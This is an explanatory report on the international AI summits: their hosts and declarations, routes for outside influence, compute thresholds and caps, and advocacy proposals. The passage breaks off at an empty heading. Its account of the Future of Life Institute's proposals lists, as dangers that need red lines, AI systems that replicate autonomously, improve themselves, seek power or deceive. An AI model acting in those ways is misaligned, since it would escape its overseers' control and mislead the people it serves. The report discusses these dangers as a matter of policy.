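# AI summits as venues for influencing policy on compute and frontier AI

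## How the AI summits work and what counts as influence

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Ministers, AI company executives, researchers and a smaller number of civil society groups attend, and heads of government join some sessions. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a summit, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. Each summit so far has produced at least one non-binding declaration that governments endorse. Some people have used the summits to press for limits on the most capable AI systems and on the computing power used to train them.

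| Summit | Dates and host | Main output | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023, United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, South Korea with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU |
| | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
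| | | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025, France with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries on the day; 64 signatories in a later count |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026, India | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February 2026 |
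| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027, Switzerland | To come | To come |
| 2028 summit | United Arab Emirates | To come | To come |

Endorsement totals can change because the lists stay open after a summit ends. The UK government, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed 28 countries and the European Union, and added New Zealand almost a year later. The Brussels Times, in *Paris Summit* (2025), reported 58 countries on the closing day in Paris. HCAMag, in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, reported 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported that the New Delhi total rose from 88 to 91 in three days.

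A long list of signatories also doesn't mean much appetite for restriction, because a broad, mild text is easier to sign. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* observes that the subject widened over the first three summits from the safety of advanced AI to a broad set of topics. The two Seoul lists, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), are shorter and don't include China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text.

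The United Nations runs a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is easy to confuse with the summit series. It opened in July 2026 at Palexpo, the Geneva conference centre that will also house the 2027 summit.

### Who decides what

The summits have no treaty or permanent office behind them, so the host makes most of the decisions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo by thirty authors at universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, says the host country picks the guests, sets the agenda and has the final say on it. It adds that the focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. After Bletchley, the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that South Korea and France would be as free as the United Kingdom had been to shape an agenda around national goals.

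Hosts have used their discretion to set very different guest lists. The UK government limited the Bletchley summit to around 100 participants, according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), refers to participants from over 100 countries, and India admitted the general public. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the summits still had informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

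"Sherpas" (the personal representatives of heads of government) and their staff negotiate the declaration and settle it before the summit. For Bletchley, the British representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, started talking to other governments and leading AI companies in September 2023, about two months ahead.

Leaked or published drafts show roughly when a summit text is settled. On 10 February 2026, the Council of the European Union sent member states a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration with the list of endorsers still blank (*AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)*, 2026). The final version, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade put online (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), differs from that draft only in spelling, grammar and the list of endorsers, so nothing of substance changed in the last eight days before the summit or at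 the summit itself. A year earlier, the Council had circulated the Paris text three days before the summit, noting only a minor change to the title (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The UK published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the meeting, which left little room for that day's discussions to shape it.

Little drafting happens at the summits themselves. The first day at Bletchley consisted largely of roundtables that mixed officials, companies, academics and civil society. On the second day a smaller group met, which the UK government listed in *Safety Testing* (2023) as leaders from ten countries and the EU, and ten AI companies. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul, where the heads of government met by video and the ministers met the next day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,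 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper proposing new institutions for AI, describes these as twin tracks, a large one that includes China and a small one for allies of the United States.

Besides the declaration, a summit produces a chair's summary and voluntary commitments. A chair's summary is the host's own record of the discussion, and other governments do not sign it. The UK government published its roundtable summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) "as Chair of the Summit" and stated that they were not British policy, so they commit nobody. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no law enforces. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) records that sixteen developers made such pledges at Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung. The UK government later added more names to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit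 2024* (2024).

### Where an outsider can enter

Think tanks, campaigners and academics have no seat in a government delegation. Their best chance to influence a summit comes before the host has settled the theme, and that period is short. *Collective Stewardship* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, reports that on 6 May 2026 Swiss officials told an online workshop of more than 65 people, which the Initiative helped to organise, that the format, date and scope of the Geneva summit were still open. NDTV (2026) reported that a Swiss minister announced the dates and two strategic priorities in early July. By mid-August the Swiss Federal Office of Communications had published the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

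Advocates used the planning period to send their views to the Swiss planners. ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich gathered 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. Public "Road to Geneva" consultations continue until the summit, but anyone who joins now has to argue within an existing framework, although the Swiss say they have kept it fairly open.

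The British consultation in 2023 had the same weakness. The government and its partners organised 24 events before the Bletchley summit, but ministers had already published the summit's five objectives. The UK government's summary of that engagement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), came out the day before the summit and said participants had "helped shape" the talks. It gives no example of a change that resulted from a participant's contribution, so it is good evidence that consultation took place but very weak evidence that it had any influence.

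France gave a few outside organisations a more direct role. A working group on AI governance, with 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, met for seven months before the Paris summit, according to the co-chairs' *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, as reproduced by Asians in Tech. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Paris groups' impact varied and that access to the main summit stayed restricted.

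Once sherpas are negotiating the text, an outsider has to work through a delegation. The Council marked its New Delhi draft for a limited circle of recipients, so most advocates would not have known what wording to object to unless an official told them. Groups that already have relationships with officials therefore have an advantage. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says its work includes giving advice and support around the summits.

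Side events are the easiest way to take part in a summit, but they are the furthest from the drafting of its text. For the Paris summit, the Paris Peace Forum chose 50 AI projects to showcase from 770 submissions, according to *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025). In New Delhi, Hickok and colleagues' side event drew over 400 people, yet the summit's organisers kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech. Hickok and colleagues complain that civil society groups are increasingly invited to speak but have almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions. They are campaigning for a formal role, so they have a reason to stress exclusion, but the timing of the drafts supports their complaint.

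Companies have their own route to influence because governments want them to sign commitments. Money may be another. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost of the Geneva summit at about CHF 6 million and reports that sponsors are not allowed to exert undue influence.

### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI, the subject of the first summit, means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence at the time. This definition is close to the British government's 2023 wording, and it is relative, so a model stops counting as frontier AI once newer models surpass it. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, recounts that researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations had proposed a different definition in July 2023, reserving the term for models that "could possess dangerous capabilities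 sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". That definition would cover an older model for as long as it remained dangerous, and would exclude even the most capable model if it were harmless.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, or floating point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.) For large language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

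training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. So training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

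This arithmetic is much of the reason advocates focus on compute. Nobody can tell how dangerous a planned model will be, but its developer can estimate the FLOP count before training starts, and an inspector could check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. A frontier training run also takes thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford and very few firms can make. A rule that applies only above a high FLOP count would therefore cover a handful of large companies and exempt universities and most start-ups.

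Still, compute is a proxy for capability, and as algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. A FLOP threshold could also miss small specialised models that are dangerous. CSIS mentioned that highly specialised scientific models could help someone formulate a pathogen, and the British government included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in the scope of the Bletchley summit for similar reasons. Some specialists seem unsure about the measure even for other purposes. When Velasco and colleagues listed possible criteria for admitting countries to a core group, they wrote "FLOP?", with the question mark.

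### From reporting to a compute cap

Proposals to restrict frontier AI differ a good deal in how much they would stop. From mildest to strictest:

1. Reporting. A developer tells the government about a large training run. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked this way, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
2. Testing. The developer checks the model for dangerous capabilities or lets someone else do it. CSIS reported that seven laboratories agreed around the time of Bletchley to testing by the new UK AI Safety Institute before release.
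3. Licensing. The developer needs a government's permission to train or release the model, and has to make the case for getting it.
4. A conditional stop. The developer halts if the model reaches a risk threshold, meaning a level of danger or dangerous capability, and safeguards cannot bring the risk down. At Seoul companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate, as Total Telecom, in *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, reported.
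5. A compute cap. Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute, whatever the tests show.

A compute threshold and a compute cap could use the same number. A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on a duty, such as reporting or testing, but may continue, whereas a cap forbids development above it. Confusing the terms can lead readers to mistake a reporting rule for a ban, or the reverse.

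This order holds only when other things are equal, and they rarely are. Whether a measure is voluntary and who decides that a threshold has been crossed matter as much as the measure's place in the order. A company that promises to stop if risk crosses a threshold, but sets that threshold and judges its own tests, is less constrained than a company with a legal duty to report.

### Four levels of influence

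A proposal can influence a summit's agenda, the text it produces, the commitments made, and conduct or law. It helps to distinguish these because a proposal often succeeds at one without succeeding at the next.

Influence on the agenda means that a summit discusses the idea. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 programme* for Bletchley included a roundtable on how developers should "scale responsibly", with risk thresholds among its topics. Influence on the text means that the idea reaches a declaration or a chair's summary. A declaration counts for more because other governments have to accept it. Influence on commitments means that a company or government publicly promises to do something. Influence on conduct or law means that a company changes how it trains or releases models, or that a legislature or regulator imposes a duty.

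A proposal that appears at any of these levels has been taken up, but that does not prove it caused the outcome. For example, in a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues recommended naming hosts two years ahead and having past, present and future hosts work together. In February 2026 Swissinfo, in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), reported that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, and Aletihad, in *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), added that it would also co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva. These arrangements appear to match the recommendations closely, but the memo may not have caused them, because the United Kingdom had already co-hosted the Seoul summit in 2024, before the memo was written, and governments that want to host a summit have their own reasons to claim one early. The memo's more demanding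 recommendations, for a durable secretariat and a separate track on advanced AI, had still not been adopted in July 2026.

Ideas can also pass from officials to advocates. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind that memo, so some of its recommendations may have begun with officials. An advocate who has heard what a host already plans can ask for it and count it as a win. A summit's decision can also match a recommendation by chance, because with enough papers in circulation, somebody will have asked for almost anything a summit does.

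Dates can rule out only a few claims of influence. Biden's executive order came just before the Bletchley summit, so no text adopted there can have caused the order's reporting threshold. The approaching summit may have sped up the order, but dates can't show whether it did. Better evidence would be a phrase that enters a draft after an advocate submits it, or an official who remembers where the phrase came from. The two versions of the New Delhi declaration show only that anyone who changed its substance did so before 10 February 2026.

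Observers can miss influence as well as imagine it. An adviser may have mattered a great deal by talking a delegation out of a bad clause, or by keeping a topic under discussion in a negotiation that later dropped it, but no published declaration would show this work.

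## Why a non-binding meeting might change policy

A summit declaration is not binding, but theories that political scientists developed long before the AI summits can explain why people would try to influence one. John Kingdon's account of policy windows covers timing, Peter Haas's work on expert communities covers whose advice governments take, and Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's theory of soft law covers why governments agree to texts that no court will enforce.

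### Policy windows

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. It describes three processes that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis or a striking new statistic. In the second, specialists circulate and refine proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. In the third, political conditions change through elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups.

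A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift, and officials briefly look for something to do. Kingdon calls a person who invests time and reputation in a proposal a "policy entrepreneur". When the window opens, this person presents the proposal as the answer to the problem and tries to convince politicians that it suits them. If nobody does this in time, the window closes. Proposals are more likely to succeed if they are technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who have to agree to them, so advocates do most of their work before the window opens.

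Some policy windows open on a schedule, such as when a budget or an expiring law comes up for renewal. A summit resembles these because everyone knows the date and the host needs something to announce. But Kingdon studied a national government whose legislature could turn a proposal into law. A proposal that succeeds at a summit still needs a second window at home. His account is also hard to prove wrong, since analysts tend to identify a window after a policy has gone through it.

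### Expert communities

Governments often have to coordinate on problems that their own officials don't understand. Haas (1992), introducing a journal issue on the subject, argued that governments then turn to an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. He defined its members as sharing values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy enterprise, so people who want the same law but disagree about causes or evidence don't qualify.

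Haas's mechanism starts when officials cannot estimate the consequences of their choices and their success depends on what other governments do. They ask experts to explain how the process works and what different actions would lead to. The explanation can change what officials think their country's interests are, and they may then persuade other governments. Members of the expert community also take up positions in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the original crisis. The journal issue's case studies include the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms control. In all three, experts framed the problem before governments negotiated, which helped the experts' preferred outcomes and shut out others.

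Haas accepted that power limits experts' influence. One of his contributors, John Ikenberry, studied the postwar economic settlement between Britain and the United States and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Frontier AI fits that condition poorly, because governments also see it as a source of investment and national advantage. AI researchers also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, so it is doubtful that they form a single epistemic community.

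The research behind the theory is fairly thin. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) observed that most later studies looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. Such studies can show that experts sometimes succeed, but not how often. The 1992 studies used a better method, comparing policymakers' beliefs over time and between countries with and without active experts. The changes of host at the AI summits allow a rough version of that comparison, although the hosts differ in many other ways.

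### Soft law

Abbott and Snidal (2000) compared international agreements on three dimensions: obligation (whether the text is binding), precision (how exactly it specifies conduct) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, interprets and applies it). Hard law is strong on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. The dimensions vary by degree and independently, so a voluntary code can be more precise than a binding treaty.

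Governments choose softer arrangements because they are easier to conclude, require giving up less sovereignty and let countries with different interests compromise. They also help when nobody knows how a problem will develop. A government that fears committing to the wrong rule can endorse a loose text, see how it works and tighten it later by making it binding, making it more precise or giving someone the power to check compliance.

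A non-binding text can matter because people can hold a government to it. In 1975, thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding. The following year, Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether their government was keeping the act's human rights promises.

The AI summit declarations are at the softest end of Abbott and Snidal's scale. They impose no obligation, contain little precise language and delegate nothing, so some lawyers might not call them law at all. Guzman and Meyer noted in *International Soft Law* (2010) that scholars had reached no consensus on the concept of soft law, and offered their own explanations for why states use it.

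### How often governments keep summit promises

The most systematic evidence on this comes from the University of Toronto, where volunteer researchers have published annual compliance scores for the G7 since 1996 and later extended the method to the G20. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), the latest full G7 round, covers a sample of 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. The team searched public documents and media reports for what each of the seven countries and the EU had done in the following year.

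A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers average these scores and convert them to percentages:

percentage = 50 × (score + 1)

On a promise to keep investing in helping small businesses adopt AI, for example, six members scored +1 and two scored 0, for an average of 0.75, which converts to 88%. Under this formula, a government that had started work on every promise and finished none would still score 50%.

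The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) used the same scale for the G20. The long-run averages in the table below come from *G7 France*, a collection of essays for the 2026 Évian summit, and from the G20 Research Group.

| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments assessed | 20 of 148 | 13 of 174 |
| Average compliance | 80% | 70% |
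| Long-run average | 78% | 71% |
| Host's score | Canada, 93% | Brazil, 92% |
| United States | 73% | 27% |
| Lowest-scoring commitment | Roadmap for critical minerals markets, 31% | Humanitarian aid in Gaza and Lebanon, 48% |

Recent G7 scores had been higher, at 96% for the 2023 summit and 92% for 2024. *G7 France* reports a long-run G7 average of 74% across 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects, including AI.

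These figures probably overstate the effect of the summits' non-binding promises. The G20 team prefers commitments that it can measure and that members can at least partly fulfil within a year, which excludes many of the hardest. The scores also don't show what governments would have done without the summit. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with many agreements because the agreements require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

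The wording of the G7 promises supports this. All eight members fully complied with promises to promote investment in quantum technology, support biodiversity, strengthen border enforcement and work with developing countries on infrastructure. A government would struggle to do nothing under such headings. The lowest-scoring promise was to produce something specific, a roadmap with criteria for trade in critical minerals, and no member fully kept it. Dobson, in *G7 France*, likewise found that high compliance on development came from low-cost actions that leaders controlled directly.

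A new government may also feel little need to keep its predecessor's non-binding promises. The United States scored 27% on the Rio commitments, which President Biden's administration agreed to in November 2024, two months before President Trump took office. It scored 73% on the commitments from Kananaskis, which Trump himself attended. The two sets of promises cover different subjects, which could also explain the gap.

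The AI summits have no comparable scorecard. Hickok and colleagues point out that no framework tracks what happens to one summit's deliverables by the next, and they warn that commitments could become performative. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has promised in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track the commitments itself. For now, the Toronto scores offer only an analogy. The G20 is probably the closer comparison, because the AI summits also include China and many governments with little else in common.

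### The Oxford proposals for the series

The fullest argument that the AI summits themselves have worked is an early 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group. Velasco and colleagues give three reasons for the first two summits' success. First, no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems. Second, the summits met regularly without a formal structure, so each could build on the last. In Seoul, for instance, governments got companies to promise to present risk management frameworks in Paris. Third, heads of government attended, which pushed states and companies to act.

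As part of the last reason, Velasco and colleagues write that the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI firms. This is plausible, since an employee who wants more testing can point to a promise the chief executive made in front of ministers. But the memo gives no example, and its authors describe it as a practical guide for decision-makers, not academic research.

The people who wrote the memo also had a stake in its conclusions. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and was a lead British negotiator for Seoul. Imane Bello ran the Future of Life Institute's work on the Paris summit. Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart worked for Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the memo's proposal to give leading AI companies a place in the core group. Snidal, the soft law theorist, was also a co-author. Those who worked on the summits know firsthand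 how they run, so the memo is valuable on procedure but less reliable on whether those summits succeeded.

Most of the memo concerns how to keep the series going. It considers five design elements and recommends an arrangement for each.

| Element | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; competing bids; rotation by region; joint hosts | Rotate by region, with bids from core countries in that region, and decide two years ahead |
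| Secretariat | The host and a small working group; a core team kept from summit to summit; a permanent independent office | A small core team, with freedom for each host |
| Participants | The host's choice; fixed membership by agreed criteria; a core group plus guests; all countries | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for wider participation |
| Agenda | The host's choice; parallel workstreams; joint planning by three successive hosts; an international steering committee | Joint planning by three hosts, with a steering committee from the core group |
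| Frequency | Annual, with continuing virtual meetings and working groups; roughly every six months; annual, with an interim meeting | Annual, with an interim technical and ministerial meeting |

The two tracks are meant to solve a problem with summits. Small groups can agree on more but seem exclusive, while large groups have legitimacy but tend to reach weaker agreements. Under the proposal, Track 1 would handle the governance of advanced AI, with membership based on criteria such as national AI capability or jurisdiction over leading developers. Velasco and colleagues suggest the EU and fifteen countries, including China, India and the United States, as members. Companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public, with the host setting the agenda.

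In a troika, three successive hosts would plan AI summits together. The model is the Council of the European Union, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. Each summit would follow a multi-year roadmap, so a new host could add subjects without dropping the old ones. This would be a considerable change for advocates, because a topic on the roadmap would no longer depend on one government's interest.

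Letting a core group set the agenda would also take power away from hosts, which Velasco and colleagues recognise as a problem. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it around national goals, so losing that control may reduce the enthusiasm that makes the meeting matter. They propose a compromise in which the core group decides the Track 1 agenda and the host keeps the final say over what its summit produces. A host that disliked the agenda could presumably still make sure that little came of it.

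By July 2026 the series had hosts through 2028 but still lacked the durable secretariat and the separate track. In their follow-up, Velasco and colleagues judge that this informality limits the summits' long-term effect on policy, and they argue again for the rest of the plan, including coordinated agendas and extra technical meetings. They worry that growing public engagement could displace sustained work on frontier AI.

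The choice of hosts has also departed from the memo's design. Switzerland, the 2027 host, was not on the tentative list of core countries, and under the proposed rules only those countries could bid. Geneva does fit the memo's preference for neutral venues that all the major AI powers would attend.

The summits have become less frequent. The gap was about six months between Bletchley and Seoul, nine months between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi, and it will be sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) reported that, after the Paris summit, de Zoete called for a meeting every six months, even if some were small or partly virtual, because companies were releasing new models every quarter.

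### Whether pledges delay binding rules

Critics doubt that more effective summits would be a good thing. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in the AI industry, raised this objection a month before the New Delhi summit. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argue that summits lend legitimacy to voluntary regimes when the industry needs enforceable regulation. They say public pledges create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. If legislators share the illusion, they will feel less pressure to pass a law.

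Deshmukh and colleagues also object that the summit pledges address a narrow set of future risks from the most advanced systems and offer much less on jobs, competition or children's safety online. They think campaigners have more power in national politics and in local disputes over data centres. Because every month spent on a summit takes time from that work, they ask outright whether civil society should take part.

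Even these critics think that a summit can change what people argue about, sometimes against the host's wishes. They see openings to challenge the host's framing, and they cite Bletchley, where the emphasis on existential risk provoked a debate about existing harms.

Defenders of the summits reply that pledges prepare the way for law. Velasco and colleagues say that the early commitments gave a foundation to other initiatives, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One mechanism described in the soft law literature is that companies and governments try a practice, learn what it requires, and then object less when it becomes compulsory. *Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) examines how states move from one level or type of cooperation to another, but they won't necessarily move towards stricter rules. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack,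 2010) treats hard and soft law as possible complements, alternatives or antagonists, which is compatible with both sides of this dispute.

The effect of a pledge depends on what would have happened without it. If a legislature was close to passing a strict law and company promises made it seem less urgent, AI Now is right. If no law was coming, the pledge did little harm and may have produced wording that a later legislature could use. The answer could well differ between countries. A minister citing company pledges as a reason to reject a bill would be evidence for the objection, and a statute that borrows its terms from a pledge would be evidence for the reply.

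### Four predictions

The theories and the G7 and G20 scores suggest four predictions about the AI summits.

*The host's priorities matter more than the quality of the papers.* This prediction follows from Kingdon's account, in which a good proposal makes no progress until political conditions favor it, and from Haas's concession that power limits what experts can achieve. If it is right, a change of host should alter the agenda even when the experts and their arguments stay much the same. A host adopting a well-argued proposal against its own evident interests would be evidence against the prediction.

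*Modest, ready-to-use text is adopted more often than a ban.* Officials short of time can paste in a paragraph that commits their government to little, whereas a compute cap would require them to forbid something that powerful companies want to do. A fair test of this claim would have to count the modest proposals that failed as well as those that succeeded. Governments might have written modest text anyway, so a high adoption rate may reflect very little influence by advocates.

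*Access matters more than publication.* In Haas's mechanism, experts gain influence when officials seek their advice or give them responsibility, which publishing a paper online doesn't achieve by itself. The Oxford group behind the memo had such access. Robert Trager, one of the group's directors, and de Zoete met Indian policymakers before the New Delhi summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi*. The school's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits the group with helping to set the summit's agenda through an officially designated dialogue. Yet the group's main structural recommendations remained unadopted that July, so access is not sufficient. The effect of access is also hard to separate from the effect of making moderate proposals, because officials may prefer to meet people whose proposals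 they already like. The best test would compare similar proposals from groups with and without contacts in government.

*A fixed next meeting makes promises more likely to be kept.* People who have promised to report on a known date risk embarrassment if they arrive with nothing. In *G7 France*, Yudina found that G7 members' compliance with their promises on Ukraine coincided with activity by their foreign ministers, though a worsening war could have caused both. The G20 is a reason for caution. Its leaders have met at least once a year since 2008, yet the G20 Research Group reports that a review by South Africa's presidency found a recent decline in performance. If fixed meetings do have this effect at the AI summits, what companies and governments promised to publish should appear in a cluster just before the next meeting, and promises without a date should be kept less often.

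## What the policy papers asked for

Advocates' papers for the summits differ in form and strictness. Some contain a declaration ready for governments to sign, others propose a treaty that would ban large training runs, and a few ask for little more than a panel discussion.

### Draft declarations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. It did not ask the Bletchley summit for one. Its policy director, Mark Brakel (2023), in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, drafted a one-page declaration under which governments would agree to:

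- meet again after six months, and every six months from then on;
- spend more public money on AI safety research;
- write national strategies that include mandatory independent audits before release, monitoring of anyone with large concentrations of compute, limits on open-source release and changes to liability law;
- set up a working group to design a global agency for advanced AI;
- encourage leading companies to share information with the British government's AI task force.

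Brakel kept his strictest demand for a separate roadmap covering the months after the summit. There he asked governments to make developers report large training runs, and then to license those runs, so that a developer would have to show it had taken the required precautions. The draft declaration did not commit governments to licensing. This made it easier to accept, but a summit could have adopted all of it without acting on the institute's main proposal for restricting compute.

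He also tried to influence who took part. He suggested speakers, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and listed twelve experts for the preparatory meetings and later working groups. The experts included Duncan Snidal, who later co-wrote the Oxford memo, and people from Google DeepMind and Inflection AI. Anthony Aguirre, one of the four hardware experts, was listed as a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He was also the institute's executive director and had signed the letter at the front of the document. If Haas is right about how experts gain influence, a place in the preparatory meetings could bring more influence than a clause in the declaration.

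The Future of Life Institute sent the organisers of the Paris summit interim recommendations in November 2024 and published its final ones on 6 February 2025. The Council of the European Union circulated the summit's text the next day, so the final version almost certainly came too late to change that text. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) asks France to have companies publish, well ahead of the summit, the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, to persuade them to accept independent verification, and to get their pledges into the EU's code of practice. It also proposes red lines for five dangers: autonomous replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. It does not propose licences for training runs, monitoring of compute or a global agency.

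The institute also wanted the summits to have a regular schedule, time for Chinese experts in the ministerial session, and the same two-track structure that the Oxford memo recommended. It suggested Singapore as a possible future host. Imane Bello worked on both documents, so they are not independent evidence of wide support for two tracks.

### A global compute cap

The most restrictive papers came from Andrea Miotti, who worked at the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, set out three policies for the Bletchley summit. (The current copy carries a date in September 2025, but Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil wrote the paper in 2023, before the summit.)

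The first policy is a global compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti and Wasil describe as "around the size of ChatGPT". The second is a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a secure international laboratory that would be the only organisation allowed to exceed the cap. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Under the third, developers of models below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a regulator that the risk was acceptably low before they could train them.

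Miotti and Wasil's timetable starts with a cap in one major country, such as the United States or the United Kingdom. That country would also build a "kill switch" to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly, and test it in regular drills. In one suggested drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Governments would receive a draft treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within twelve months. Countries that stayed out could face export controls on advanced chips, and possibly sanctions.

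The treaty itself appears in a companion paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It sets the danger threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and requires governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. States would also have to ban human-level AI, however little compute it took. The treaty only commits governments to negotiate in good faith to create the international agency that would enforce it.

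In 2023 a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have applied to products already on sale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about 21 times the cap. Miotti's treaty bans deploying, possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, and its list of obligations has no exception for existing models. Read literally, it would have required governments to take GPT-4 off the market. Yet Miotti and Wasil write that the frontier systems of the time were not powerful enough to pose an extinction risk.

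They answer that governments need a safety margin. They cite an old projection that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, and forecasts of AGI within a few years. These points may justify caution, but none of them supports 10²⁴ over, say, 10²³ or 10²⁵.

Miotti and Wasil did something unusual among advocates by saying beforehand what would count as success:

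| Outcome | What the Bletchley summit would have to produce |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | Voluntary measures that leave companies to govern themselves, with no enforcement and no limit on scaling |
| Adequate | Agreement that frontier AI development poses an extinction risk and, in principle, that governments must limit scaling and developers must prove safety first |
| Excellent | Agreement on the need for concrete scaling limits, a commitment to end the race to AGI, and recognition that an international regulator is urgent |

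Miotti and Wasil wrote a sample statement for each of their policies. The one on compute commits governments to a limit without giving a figure, so even an excellent summit wouldn't have to adopt a number. The paper asked for a ban, but its sample wording was much easier to sign.

### Threshold briefings

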